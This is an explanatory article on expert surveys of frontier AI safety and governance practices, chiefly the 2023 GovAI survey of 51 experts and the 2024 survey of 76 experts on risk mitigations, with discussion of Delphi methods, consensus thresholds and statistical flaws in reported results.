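# Expert surveys on frontier AI safety and governance practices

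## How expert opinion on AI safety practices is measured

In expert surveys on frontier AI safety practices, researchers ask specialists what the companies building the most capable AI systems should do to prevent serious harm. The specialists work at those companies, at universities, in think tanks and nonprofits, and sometimes in government. An early example, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), asked 51 experts about 50 statements. When Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues followed with a survey of 76 experts, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), they knew of no other study of expert consensus on AI safety practices. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though they asked more about risks and responsibility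 than about practices.

### Frontier developers and what they might do

"Frontier" has no agreed definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the word to general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Both definitions compare a model with others available at the time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next.

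Researchers have defined the scope of their surveys in other ways. Schuett and colleagues wrote of "AGI labs", organisations that say they want to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They also included Microsoft and Meta because both did similar research. Uuk and colleagues used the European Union AI Act's threshold of more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, which at the time probably covered models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. In practice, these definitions cover much the same companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

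A practice, in this literature, is a policy, process or organisational structure that a developer could adopt to reduce risk. Six of them recur:

- In a pre-deployment risk assessment, the developer works out what could go wrong with a model before releasing it.
- A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do particular harmful things, such as manipulating people or helping someone to misuse it.
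- In red teaming, people play the adversary and try to make the model misbehave or to get around its safeguards.
- A third-party audit is an assessment by an organisation outside the company, usually of a model before release, though auditors can also examine how the company governs itself.
- Incident reporting means telling governments or other developers about accidents and near misses.
- Security of model weights means guarding against theft of the numbers a model has learned in training, since anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

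Surveys sometimes use the same label for different content. Schuett and colleagues asked about risk assessment and capability evaluation in separate statements, whereas Uuk and colleagues included the evaluation in the assessment. Uuk and colleagues' item on incident reporting also covered sharing intelligence about cyber threats, which was a separate practice on Schuett and colleagues' 2023 list, so the two studies measured support for slightly different things under "incident reporting".

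### Why the surveys began in 2023

Schuett and colleagues explained their survey with a simple model of how safety practices become law. In the model, companies experiment with different practices, and best practices emerge from the experiments. Standards bodies then draw on the best practices, and finally legislators write the standards into law, though these steps often run in parallel. The survey was meant to help best practices emerge by showing which ideas already had broad support and which needed more work.

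"Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance", a survey conducted in spring 2023, drew its 50 statements from practices that labs already followed or had announced, proposals in the literature and conversations with colleagues. OpenAI had hired outside evaluators to test GPT-4 for risky behaviour before its release, and several labs had published something about their safety plans, but nobody outside the industry seemed to be writing best practices for companies trying to build AGI. European legislators were arguing over how the proposed AI Act should treat general-purpose models, and the White House called in the heads of several labs on 4 May, while the survey was still open.

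The AI Act was already law when Uuk and colleagues published their results in November 2024, and codes of practice under it were due by May 2025. They addressed the results to the people drafting those codes.

### Three different questions

Researchers have asked experts what AI companies should do, which safety practices work, and how dangerous AI is. Answers to the first question are easy to mistake for answers to the other two.

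Schuett and colleagues asked experts whether they agreed with statements about what developers should do, such as "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." Experts who agreed had presumably weighed the benefit of audits against their cost and feasibility, but the survey records only whether they agreed. The statements also gave no dates, and Schuett and colleagues thought that some respondents might have had the present in mind and others the last years before AGI.

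Uuk and colleagues asked experts to rate 27 measures on whether they would reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The experts had to assume that the law required the measure, the company implemented it well and a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions keep politics out of the ratings, but they also mean that a high rating for audits does not predict how audits will perform where auditors are weak or nobody enforces the rules.

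Saeri and colleagues asked experts how likely AI risks were to cause harm over the next five years. For each risk they had expertise in, respondents divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 15 points on "catastrophic" estimated a 15% chance of an outcome such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers did not ask which mitigations would work.

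An expert's estimate of catastrophic risk, support for a safety practice, and view of whether that practice would work can't be derived from one another. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 30% can both strongly agree that developers should assess risks before release, because an assessment is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. An expert who is very worried about catastrophe may still doubt that an audit would catch the problem.

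### Agreement shares and means

Surveys of practices mostly use a five-point Likert scale. Respondents read a statement and choose "strongly disagree", "somewhat disagree", "neither agree nor disagree", "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree". Schuett and colleagues gave these answers the values -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2, and also offered "I don't know". The *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems* likewise asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. The format is quick (the median respondent in 2023 finished in 11 minutes), but it is vulnerable to acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content.

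Two figures usually summarise the answers. The agreement share is the percentage of respondents who somewhat or strongly agree. Mean agreement, written M, is the average of the values. Suppose that ten experts rate two practices, A and B:

| Answer | Value | Practice A | Practice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Somewhat agree | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 0 | 2 | 0 |
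| Somewhat disagree | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly disagree | -2 | 0 | 2 |
| Agreement share | | 80% | 80% |
| Mean agreement (M) | | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.4 | 1.6 |

For A the mean is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.8. For B it is (8 × 2 + 2 × -2) / 10 = 1.2. The standard deviation, which measures how far the answers typically lie from their mean, is four times as large for B. Nobody opposes A or strongly supports it, while B has eight strong supporters and two strong opponents. Both have 80% agreement, so that figure alone can't distinguish them, and a reader who saw only the means might think B was the less contested practice.

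Averaging the responses assumes that the step from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" is as large as the step from neutral to "somewhat agree". Schuett and colleagues excluded "I don't know" answers from the means but counted them in the percentages. About a quarter of their respondents gave that answer on enterprise risk management, a company-wide framework for handling risk, so the agreement share for that practice could not have exceeded about 75% even if everyone else had agreed.

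### Choosing the experts

There is no register of AI safety experts from which to draw names at random, so researchers use purposive samples, choosing people for what they know. Schuett and colleagues chose sectors, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and added individuals from elsewhere. This gave them a list, or sampling frame, of 92 people. They judged expertise by publications and professional role, also considered who was likely to take part, and acknowledged that the list probably favoured people they already knew. Uuk and colleagues compiled 303 names from Google Scholar, papers they considered influential, recommendations and their own networks.

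Statistical theory lets researchers calculate a range that probably contains the opinion of the whole population from a random sample, but not from a purposive one. Schuett and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals around their means. These are a useful reminder of how few people answered, but they cannot correct for any bias in the list of people invited.

### The Delphi method

A single questionnaire records what experts think before they have heard one another. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s for the US Air Force, adds further rounds. It usually runs like this:

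1. The organisers recruit a panel and send out a questionnaire that asks for ratings and, often, for reasons.
2. They summarise the replies, for instance as a histogram for each question with the reasons beside it, and remove all names.
3. The panellists read the summary and either keep their ratings or change them.
4. The organisers repeat the exercise for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop moving.

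Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires. Anyone whose estimate fell outside the interquartile range, the middle half of the answers, was asked to defend or reconsider it. Saeri and colleagues used three rounds, in September, October and November 2025.

Opinions in a Delphi study usually converge, mainly between the first and second rounds. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that accuracy also improved on questions whose answers the organisers could check. A question such as whether developers should commission audits has no answer to check against, and panellists may converge without having learned anything. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Schifano and Niederberger (2025),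 in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, described an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group once the feedback showed agreement above 75%. They also suggest that some panellists may go along with the majority just to end the process.

A policy Delphi, by contrast, is meant to draw out opposing positions and the reasons behind them. It suits questions with no single correct answer, and its organisers deliberately recruit a mixed panel. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran one with 29 European experts in 2024. They did not send the first-round results back in full, and they let newcomers join in the second round, explaining that they were not trying to produce a group opinion. Schifano and Niederberger count feedback of interim results among the defining features of any Delphi, which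 makes this study a borderline case.

### When a panel counts as agreeing

*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* points out that "consensus" can mean that respondents agree with a statement or that they agree with one another. A panel that unanimously rejects a practice has reached consensus only in the second sense. Researchers measure consensus against a numerical threshold, called a consensus criterion. Ideally, they set it before seeing any answers, since otherwise they can choose one that their results happen to meet. One review covered in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* found thresholds ranging from 20% to 100% agreement, although most were 60% or higher.

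Ojanen and colleagues measured consensus by adding the percentages of respondents who chose either of the two answers at the same end of a five-point scale. They called consensus high above 80%, medium above 70% and low above 60%. Saeri and colleagues set a stricter test for ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, requiring at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median (the middle answer) and more than 60% to be exactly on it. They applied no such test to the probabilities of harm and reported averages and distributions instead.

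Whether a practice reaches consensus can depend on the criterion. Under the European rule, practices A and B in the table both reach medium consensus, because 80% agree with each and the threshold for "high" is just above 80%. Under the rule of Saeri and colleagues, A passes easily because every answer is within one point of the median and 80% equal the median. B fails because the two opponents' answers are four points from the median.

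### Consensus documents without a count

Some documents described as a "consensus" are not based on ratings. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of priorities for technical research on AI safety, began as a draft by a planning committee of eight scientists. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and the text was then revised over several rounds in response to written and spoken comments. Contributors took part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. A second conference, in May 2026, updated the text in much the same way. For both years, the account of the process gives the number of participants and countries, but not how many participants disagreed with any part of the text.

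Unlike a questionnaire, such a procedure lets participants repair a bad sentence, and people from rival companies and governments end up with wording they can all accept. But when an objection succeeds, the drafters soften or delete the passage, and later readers cannot tell how many people objected. A survey's wording is fixed beforehand, so the percentages show how many respondents disagreed. However, respondents cannot correct a badly worded statement. Schuett and colleagues later acknowledged that one of their statements, on releasing powerful models only through a controlled interface, only asked labs to "strongly consider" the step, and that a more direct version might have drawn less agreement.

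## The 2023 GovAI survey: 51 experts rate 50 practices

Schuett and colleagues ran their 2023 survey at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement, and seven of the 50 statements each had 98% agreement (50 of 51 people). There were only 103 disagreements in total, and 41 of them were with seven other statements, most of which would have labs hold a model back or tell outsiders about it in advance.

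### How GovAI ran the survey

The team emailed its questionnaire to 92 people and kept it open from 26 April to 8 May 2023. Fifty-one people answered, a response rate of 55.4%, which is high for a survey in this field. The team sent reminders in the last three days, partly in case spam filters had caught the earlier emails. It collected names in a separate form from the answers so that lab employees could criticise the industry anonymously.

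Respondents first read short definitions of AGI, AGI labs and a safety and governance practice. They then rated the statements, gave their gender and sector, and could name practices they thought were missing. Thirty statements required an answer and 20 were optional. Between 36 and 39 people rated each optional statement, and the survey collected 2,285 ratings in total, including 98 "I don't know" answers. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which is about 13 to 15 seconds per statement. The ratings are first reactions to single sentences, and respondents did not have to justify them.

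The team took some of the statements from labs' own practices and plans. It included third-party model audits, for example, because OpenAI had said it planned to commission them. One evaluator quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety* later suggested that this may have made lab staff more likely to agree with the statements, because some described their own employers' practices.

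### Seven practices with 98% agreement

Mean agreement across the 50 statements was 1.39, a little closer to "somewhat agree" than to "strongly agree". Disagreement made up 4.5% of all ratings, or 4.7% excluding "I don't know" answers. More than half of respondents agreed with 49 of the statements, and more than half strongly agreed with 28.

Seven practices tied for the highest agreement share. In each case 50 respondents agreed and one did not:

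| Practice | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | The remaining answer | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 47 | 3 | Neither | 1.90 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 44 | 6 | I don't know | 1.88 |
| Third-party model audits | 43 | 7 | Somewhat disagree | 1.80 |
| Safety restrictions on use | 42 | 8 | Neither | 1.80 |
| External red teaming | 42 | 8 | Strongly disagree | 1.76 |
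| Monitoring of deployed systems | 40 | 10 | Somewhat disagree | 1.75 |
| Internal review of research before publication | 38 | 12 | Strongly disagree | 1.69 |

The order within this group means little. The 95% confidence intervals for risk assessment (about 1.8 to 2.0) and red teaming (about 1.6 to 1.9) overlap. Also, 47 of 51 respondents chose the top answer for risk assessment, so the scale can't show whether they consider it merely sensible or the most important thing a lab can do.

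The statements were very general. Schuett and colleagues asked experts whether labs should take "extensive measures to identify, analyze, and evaluate risks" before deployment, put "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models, and "closely monitor deployed systems". They did not define "extensive", "appropriate" or "powerful". An expert who pictured a week of testing by the lab's own staff and one who pictured six months of testing with a veto for outsiders could both strongly agree with the statement on risk assessment. The team kept the statements abstract on purpose and called the resulting agreement "a feature, not a bug".

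Several statements just below the top seven were similar. Forty-nine respondents agreed that labs should use state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques (M = 1.75), which are methods for making a model behave as its developers intend. Forty-nine also agreed that labs should report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs (1.72), and that "a significant fraction" of staff should work on safety rather than on making models more capable (1.69). The last statement doesn't define "a significant fraction", so a lab with 5% of its staff on safety and one with 40% might both say they complied.

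Pausing development is the most demanding of the highly rated practices, because stopping work on a model could cost a company far more than testing it. Of the 51 respondents, 47 agreed that labs should stop development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected" (M = 1.61). But whoever applies the rule must make the hard decision about which capabilities are "sufficiently" dangerous. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that it was still unclear what a lab should do after finding such a capability, and whether several labs could pause together.

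### Security, oversight and release

Seven statements dealt with information security and related controls:

| Practice | Agreement share | M | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security incident response plan | 97.4% | 1.74 | 39 |
| Protection against espionage | 97.4% | 1.63 | 38 |
| Sharing security information across the industry | 92.1% | 1.49 | 38 |
| Information security standards | 78.4% | 1.48 | 51 |
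| Dual control of critical decisions | 84.2% | 1.43 | 38 |
| Military-grade information security | 88.2% | 1.40 | 51 |
| Tracking copies of model weights | 76.9% | 1.31 | 39 |

An incident response plan, which sets out what a lab will do after a cyberattack, is cheap and common in other industries. Dual control requires at least two people to approve a critical step, such as a change to the training data. Under the much more demanding "military-grade" statement, a lab's security should grow with the capabilities of its models, "eventually matching or exceeding that of intelligence agencies". Support was weaker than for the response plan, but 45 of 51 people agreed, 30 of them strongly. The word "eventually" probably increased agreement, since respondents could accept the goal without expecting any lab to meet it in 2023.

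Thirty-one respondents strongly agreed that labs should comply with security standards, seven said they didn't know, and three strongly disagreed, the most for any statement. The statement named two standards as examples, and Schuett and colleagues later thought this made it too specific for respondents who didn't know those standards.

Enterprise risk management had the same problem, with 13 people (25.5%) answering "I don't know". The statement cited a US government framework for AI risk and an international standard for general risk management, and the team suspected that many respondents knew neither. Of the 38 who gave a rating, 29 (76%) agreed, compared with 56.9% of everyone who answered. The lower figure mostly reflects unfamiliarity. But the practice's mean score of 1.00, which excludes the "I don't know" answers, is still among the lowest, so a clearer description might not have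 moved it far up the list.

Respondents were more supportive of giving particular people responsibility for risk. They favoured a risk committee on the board of directors (1.39), a senior executive in charge of risk (1.38) and an internal audit team that reports directly to the board (1.29). In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that any of the labs had these arrangements, which are routine in banking. Third-party audits of a lab's governance scored 1.34, well below the 1.80 for audits of models. The researchers thought governance audits might simply be less well known.

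Respondents broadly supported transparency when it left labs some discretion. They agreed that labs should publish their strategies for keeping systems safe and aligned (1.50), the results of internal risk assessments (1.43), and the results of outside scrutiny (1.42). The last two statements made an exception for results that would reveal proprietary information or create significant risks, which a lab could interpret broadly enough to publish very little.

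Respondents agreed less strongly with statements about how labs should release models. Staged deployment, in which a lab begins with a few users and adds more as its confidence grows, had a mean of 1.33. Not open-sourcing powerful models unless the lab can show that doing so is safe had a mean of 1.25, but opinions were more divided, with 29 people strongly agreeing and seven disagreeing. The team originally titled this statement "No open-sourcing" but changed it to "no unsafe open-sourcing" in the paper to avoid misunderstanding. The statement that labs should treat a significant update to a model much like a new model and repeat the risk assessment had a mean of 1.14, and seven people disagreed with it. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the right way to release a model depends on circumstances that a one-sentence statement cannot cover.

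### The least popular practices

The seven statements with the lowest means were these:

| Practice | Agree | Neither | Disagree | I don't know | M | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify other labs before deployment | 42.1% | 28.9% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 0.44 | 38 |
| Avoid capability jumps | 56.8% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 0.64 | 37 |
| Inter-lab scrutiny before deployment | 59.0% | 7.7% | 15.4% | 17.9% | 0.72 | 39 |
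| Notify affected parties before deployment | 55.6% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 22.2% | 0.89 | 36 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 72.5% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.90 | 51 |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 77.8% | 11.1% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 0.97 | 36 |
| Enterprise risk management | 56.9% | 11.8% | 5.9% | 25.5% | 1.00 | 51 |

Every mean is above zero, so on average the experts supported each practice. But five of the seven statements were optional, and 12 to 15 people skipped each of those. If people skipped statements they had no firm view on, the published percentages understate how many experts were undecided. The ranking of these seven is also rough. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 0.8 for notifying other labs and about 0.6 to 1.2 for notifying a state actor, so the two overlap.

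Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority agreement. This reflects indifference more than opposition, since 16 people agreed, five disagreed, 11 chose the midpoint and six said they didn't know. Respondents may have doubted that rivals would warn each other of a release. Schuett and colleagues suggested that labs might already be doing so, because OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude on the same day. That is weak evidence, since companies watching each other can choose the same date without notifying each other.

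The statement on capability jumps was that labs should not deploy models "much more capable than any existing models". Of the 37 people who answered, 21 agreed and six disagreed, the highest rate of disagreement in the survey. Unlike most statements on the list, this one is a prohibition, and it makes no exception for a model that has passed every test. Respondents who trusted careful testing therefore had a reason to reject it, while those who thought testing would miss the dangers of an unfamiliar system had a reason to support it.

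Inter-lab scrutiny means letting researchers from other labs examine a powerful model before release. It resembles a third-party audit, but the examiners work for competitors. Agreement was 98% for audits and 59% for inter-lab scrutiny, although part of the gap comes from the seven people who answered "I don't know". The comparison suggests that experts cared who examined the model.

Similarly, 49 of 51 respondents agreed that labs should report accidents and near misses to "appropriate state actors" and other labs, but only 37 agreed that labs should notify appropriate state actors before deploying a powerful model. Unlike an accident report, advance notice would apply to every powerful model, even if nothing had gone wrong, and might invite a government to intervene. Respondents gave registering large training runs with a state actor a similar rating to advance notice (1.06). Schuett and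 colleagues had deliberately not named a specific state actor, and they guessed that people were unsure which body would be appropriate.

Treating internal deployment like external deployment would mean assessing a model's risks before a lab's own staff use it, for instance to write code. The share of experts who agreed, 77.8%, was almost the same as for security standards, but the mean score was 0.97, compared with 1.48 for security standards. Only 28% of those who answered strongly agreed, compared with 61% for security standards, so most supporters of the internal deployment practice agreed only somewhat.

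The questionnaire had no space for reasons, so any explanation of a low rating is conjecture. An expert who gave a low rating to notifying a government in advance might have thought it harmful or useless, or might have liked the idea but thought it would never happen. Someone drafting a rule would need to respond differently to each of these reasons.

### Lab staff, academics and civil society

Schuett and colleagues reported that staff at AGI labs agreed with the practices more than any other group. The overall mean was 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society (think tanks and nonprofits) and 1.16 for academia. The differences between labs and each of the other groups were statistically significant, but the difference between academia and civil society was not. In *New Survey* (2023), a summary of the survey, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that the experts closest to the technology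 seemed to show the highest average agreement. This would be notable because lab staff would have to follow the practices.

The comparison between lab respondents and academics rests on a test that treats each rating as if it came from a different person. The Mann-Whitney U test pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first has the higher value, with a tie counting as half. This count, U, can't exceed the number of pairs. Schuett and colleagues report a U of 325,295, but the 25 lab respondents and 13 academics they count form only 25 × 13 = 325 pairs.

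A number that large is possible only if the test treated each rating as a separate observation. With 50 ratings per person, there would be up to 1,250 ratings from labs and 650 from academics, which form 812,500 pairs. But the test assumes independent observations, and one person's ratings are correlated. Somebody who is enthusiastic about regulation will tend to rate many practices highly, and somebody who avoids extreme answers will repeatedly choose "somewhat agree".

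If each person gives m ratings, and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then by a standard approximation N ratings carry about as much information about the group's average as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With m = 50 and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 1,250 lab ratings would then be equivalent to about 116 independent ratings, and the 650 academic ratings to about 60. A test that treats all the ratings as independent will find "significant" differences far too easily.

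Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. The survey is vulnerable to it because all of a respondent's ratings belong to the same sector. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* describes the equivalent design in neuroscience, where many measurements come from each cell and each cell belongs to one experimental group, and warns that ignoring the clustering produces false positives. A simple remedy would have been to average each respondent's ratings and compare the 25 averages from one sector with the 13 from the other.

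Schuett and colleagues report U = 1,106,715 for the comparison between labs and civil society. But they count 13 civil-society respondents, so U could be at most 812,500 even if all the ratings were pooled. Either the statistic or the description of the data behind it must be wrong.

The overall means don't match the paper's table of means by sector for each practice either. Averaging the 50 values in each column gives 1.42 for labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academics slightly ahead of lab staff. The table includes 11 academics and the text reports 13, which might explain some of the gap for academia. Both give 25 lab respondents, so a difference in numbers can't explain the gap for labs. Weighting the practices by how many lab staff rated them raises the lab figure only to 1.44. Outside researchers can't check which figures are right, because the team left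 respondents' sectors out of the published data to protect their anonymity. There is therefore little evidence that lab staff were the most supportive group.

For single practices, the team compared how many people in each sector had chosen each answer. None of the differences were significant, but with groups this small the tests could easily have missed real ones. The practices below are among those with the widest gaps:

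| Practice | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training of dangerous models | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Pre-register large training runs | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Comply with security standards | 1.27 | 1.89 | 1.70 |
| Have an internal audit team | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Allow inter-lab scrutiny | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
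| Give independent researchers access | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Lab staff were less supportive of pausing and of involving the state. Their average response on pausing was still above "somewhat agree", but 20 of the 22 academics and civil-society respondents in the table strongly agreed and the other two somewhat agreed. The published means and standard errors imply that both people who opposed pausing worked at labs, as did all three who strongly disagreed with security standards.

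By contrast, lab respondents rated inter-lab scrutiny more favourably than outsiders did. Perhaps lab researchers trusted their peers at other companies to understand a model, while outsiders doubted that competitors would be independent examiners. Only 18 lab respondents and 12 people from academia and civil society combined rated the practice, so a few different answers could have narrowed the gap considerably.

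The gaps are weak evidence that lab staff support scrutiny by fellow researchers and resist constraints from governments. The gaps on pausing, state notification and inter-lab scrutiny fit that account, but the gap on internal audit doesn't, since internal auditors are a company's own employees. Some large gaps will also appear by chance in 50 comparisons between small groups.

Schuett and colleagues also looked for groups of like-minded respondents across sectors, using an algorithm that grouped people by the similarity of their answers, gender and sector. Four groups fitted the data best, but they were poorly separated. Men's and women's answers did not differ significantly overall or on any single practice. The team had also planned regression analyses of sector and gender but dropped them because the sample was too small.

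### Fifty more practices and the obstacles to all of them

When asked what the list lacked, respondents proposed another 50 practices. Only two came from more than one person: an internal review board and a "merge and assist" clause, which is a promise like the one in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that is close to building AGI and help it instead. Several respondents also wanted labs to be able to put the benefit of society ahead of profit, for instance through a board with a mandate to do so or legal protection against investor lawsuits.

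Some proposals sharpened statements already on the list. One respondent wanted labs to register not only that a large training run was coming but also its computing power, data and number of parameters. Another wanted evaluations during training, with labs ready to stop a run that looked dangerous. Others raised matters that the questionnaire had left out altogether:

- protection for whistleblowers
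- tracking of how far models can automate AI research
- public predictions of how often harmful incidents will occur
- citizens' assemblies on how much risk is acceptable
- disclosure of the labour practices behind training and of its environmental costs
- caps on the size of models
- precautions in case AI systems turn out to be sentient

Nobody rated these suggestions, so it is unknown how much support each would have received. A cap on model size would have been useful to test because it is both costly and concrete. The closest statement in the survey, that labs should increase the computing power for their largest training runs "only gradually", had a mean score of 1.16.

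On 5 May, three days before the survey closed, GovAI held a one-hour online workshop for the people it had invited to take the survey. Twenty-one people attended, and they were allowed to repeat what others said but not to reveal who said it. The organisers also reminded them to fill in the questionnaire, so some may have answered after hearing others discuss the subject.

Workshop participants discussed obstacles to best practices, which one of them divided into obstacles to working out what the practices are and obstacles to getting labs to follow them. In the first group, participants mentioned a lack of agreed criteria for judging model audits and capability evaluations, and of agreed definitions for terms such as AGI. They also said that the field was changing quickly, that refining a practice takes time, and that experts disagreed about how soon AGI might arrive. The lack of criteria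 for audits is notable because 98% of survey respondents, drawn from the same pool of experts, wanted labs to commission audits.

The obstacles to adoption were mainly about incentives and law. A lab might give up profit for safety only if its competitors did the same, and each could tell itself that if it slowed down, a less responsible company would win. Competition law might penalise labs for cooperating, for example by notifying one another or examining one another's models. Liability was another worry, because a lab that documents a risk may create evidence for a future lawsuit. That would discourage labs from publishing risk assessments, a practice supported by 86.5% of those who rated it.

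Participants then suggested research on how to set thresholds, such as an amount of computing power, and adjust them over time; how outsiders could examine a model without learning a company's secrets; and how labs could monitor the use of their systems without invading users' privacy. Many of their suggestions concerned enforcement. They wanted an outside auditor to check whether labs followed the practices and speak up if they did not, binding rules or public pressure to push labs to comply, and a detailed comparison of what each lab was doing.

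## The 2024 mitigations survey: 76 experts rate what would reduce four risks

In August 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk from general-purpose AI. The 2023 survey had instead asked what labs should do, and an expert can support an easy precaution without expecting it to help much. On average, 61% of respondents agreed that a given measure would effectively reduce a given risk. The lowest figure was 16%, for making models "unlearn" harmful capabilities to protect democratic processes. The highest was 91%, for incident reporting to protect critical sectors and guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

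### From 37 measures to 27

The team worked mainly at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, with co-authors at KU Leuven, Stanford and GovAI. Noemi Dreksler of GovAI also worked on the 2023 survey. The team searched academic papers, company reports and policy documents for measures that plausibly reduce risk. They favoured those that experts had recommended for similar risks, that had worked in related fields, or that only some companies had adopted. They described the choice as partly subjective. Saeri, George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, later extracted 831 mitigations from 13 published frameworks, so any list of 27 must merge or omit many of them.

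The team piloted an earlier list of 37 measures with 15 people at a workshop during a Center for Human-Compatible AI conference in California in June 2024. Participants gave their highest ratings to "intolerable risk thresholds", which are red lines that force a company to stop. They gave their lowest ratings to labels for AI-generated content, limits on deepfakes, dual control of critical decisions, access restrictions for users who had misused a model, and ethics reviews. No measure was rated extremely effective by a majority. One participant commented that audits are powerful only if somebody has defined acceptable risk and can keep a failing model off the market.

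The team then shortened the list. It dropped labels and deepfake limits, and combined dual control and ethics boards with board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams in a package called "risk-focused governance structures". Between 59% and 79% of respondents in the main survey rated this package effective, depending on the risk. The package includes two of the pilot's five weakest measures, and the ratings can't show which parts respondents had in mind.

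### Who rated what

Of the 303 experts invited, 76 answered: 29 in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in CBRN risks and 8 in critical infrastructure. Only about 8% worked in industry.

Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure, if implemented by providers of large general-purpose models, "would effectively reduce" each of the four risks. Besides the usual five answers, they could choose "I don't know", or "not feasible" if they thought the science was too immature for the measure to be implemented robustly. They could then explain their answers. After the ratings, they picked the ten measures they thought would together reduce the risks most, and could suggest others. The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to help find patterns in the roughly 120 pages of written answers, then checked the summaries by hand.

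Each expert could rate all 27 measures against all four risks, for up to 108 ratings. The published percentages pool everyone's ratings, so CBRN specialists supplied at most 12 of the 76 answers on whether a measure would reduce CBRN risks. The other answers came from people with different expertise, who may have known little about how a biological attack unfolds.

### What the instructions took out of the answer

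Respondents had to assume that each measure was legally binding, well executed and competently overseen, so their ratings reflect what a measure could achieve under good conditions. These assumptions set aside most of the obstacles that experts had discussed at the 2023 workshop.

These conditions help some measures more than others. An audit depends on the auditor's skill and on somebody acting on the findings, and the instructions tell experts to assume both. Assuming that an audit is "well executed" nearly amounts to assuming that it works, since an audit that missed a serious danger was arguably not executed well. Protection against theft of model weights depends less on a regulator's competence, so the conditions help it less.

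The assumption also makes it unclear when experts should choose "not feasible". An expert who believes that no current unlearning method reliably removes a model's knowledge of pathogen design could imagine a method that works and agree, tick "not feasible", or judge the existing methods and disagree.

Several respondents complained that their ratings depended on significant "ifs", such as whether anyone would verify compliance. Uuk and colleagues accepted that the survey may have overestimated how well some measures would work in practice. Respondents also weren't asked how much each measure would reduce a risk, so an expert who thinks an audit would cut a risk by 5% and one who thinks it would halve it can both agree that it "would effectively reduce" the risk.

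### Ratings by risk

The table shows the percentage of respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed that a measure would reduce each risk, and the percentage who put it among their ten.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 | 55 |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 | 53 |
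| Third-party model audits | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 | 64 |
| Advanced model access for vetted researchers | 75 | 66 | 82 | 80 | 39 |
| External assessment of a company's testing | 79 | 63 | 83 | 74 | 45 |
| Whistleblower protections | 72 | 66 | 75 | 70 | 54 |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 74 | 59 | 79 | 63 | 49 |
| Input and output filtering | 68 | 51 | 84 | 66 | 42 |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 72 | 51 | 78 | 54 | 45 |
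| Capability restrictions | 72 | 49 | 75 | 33 | 41 |
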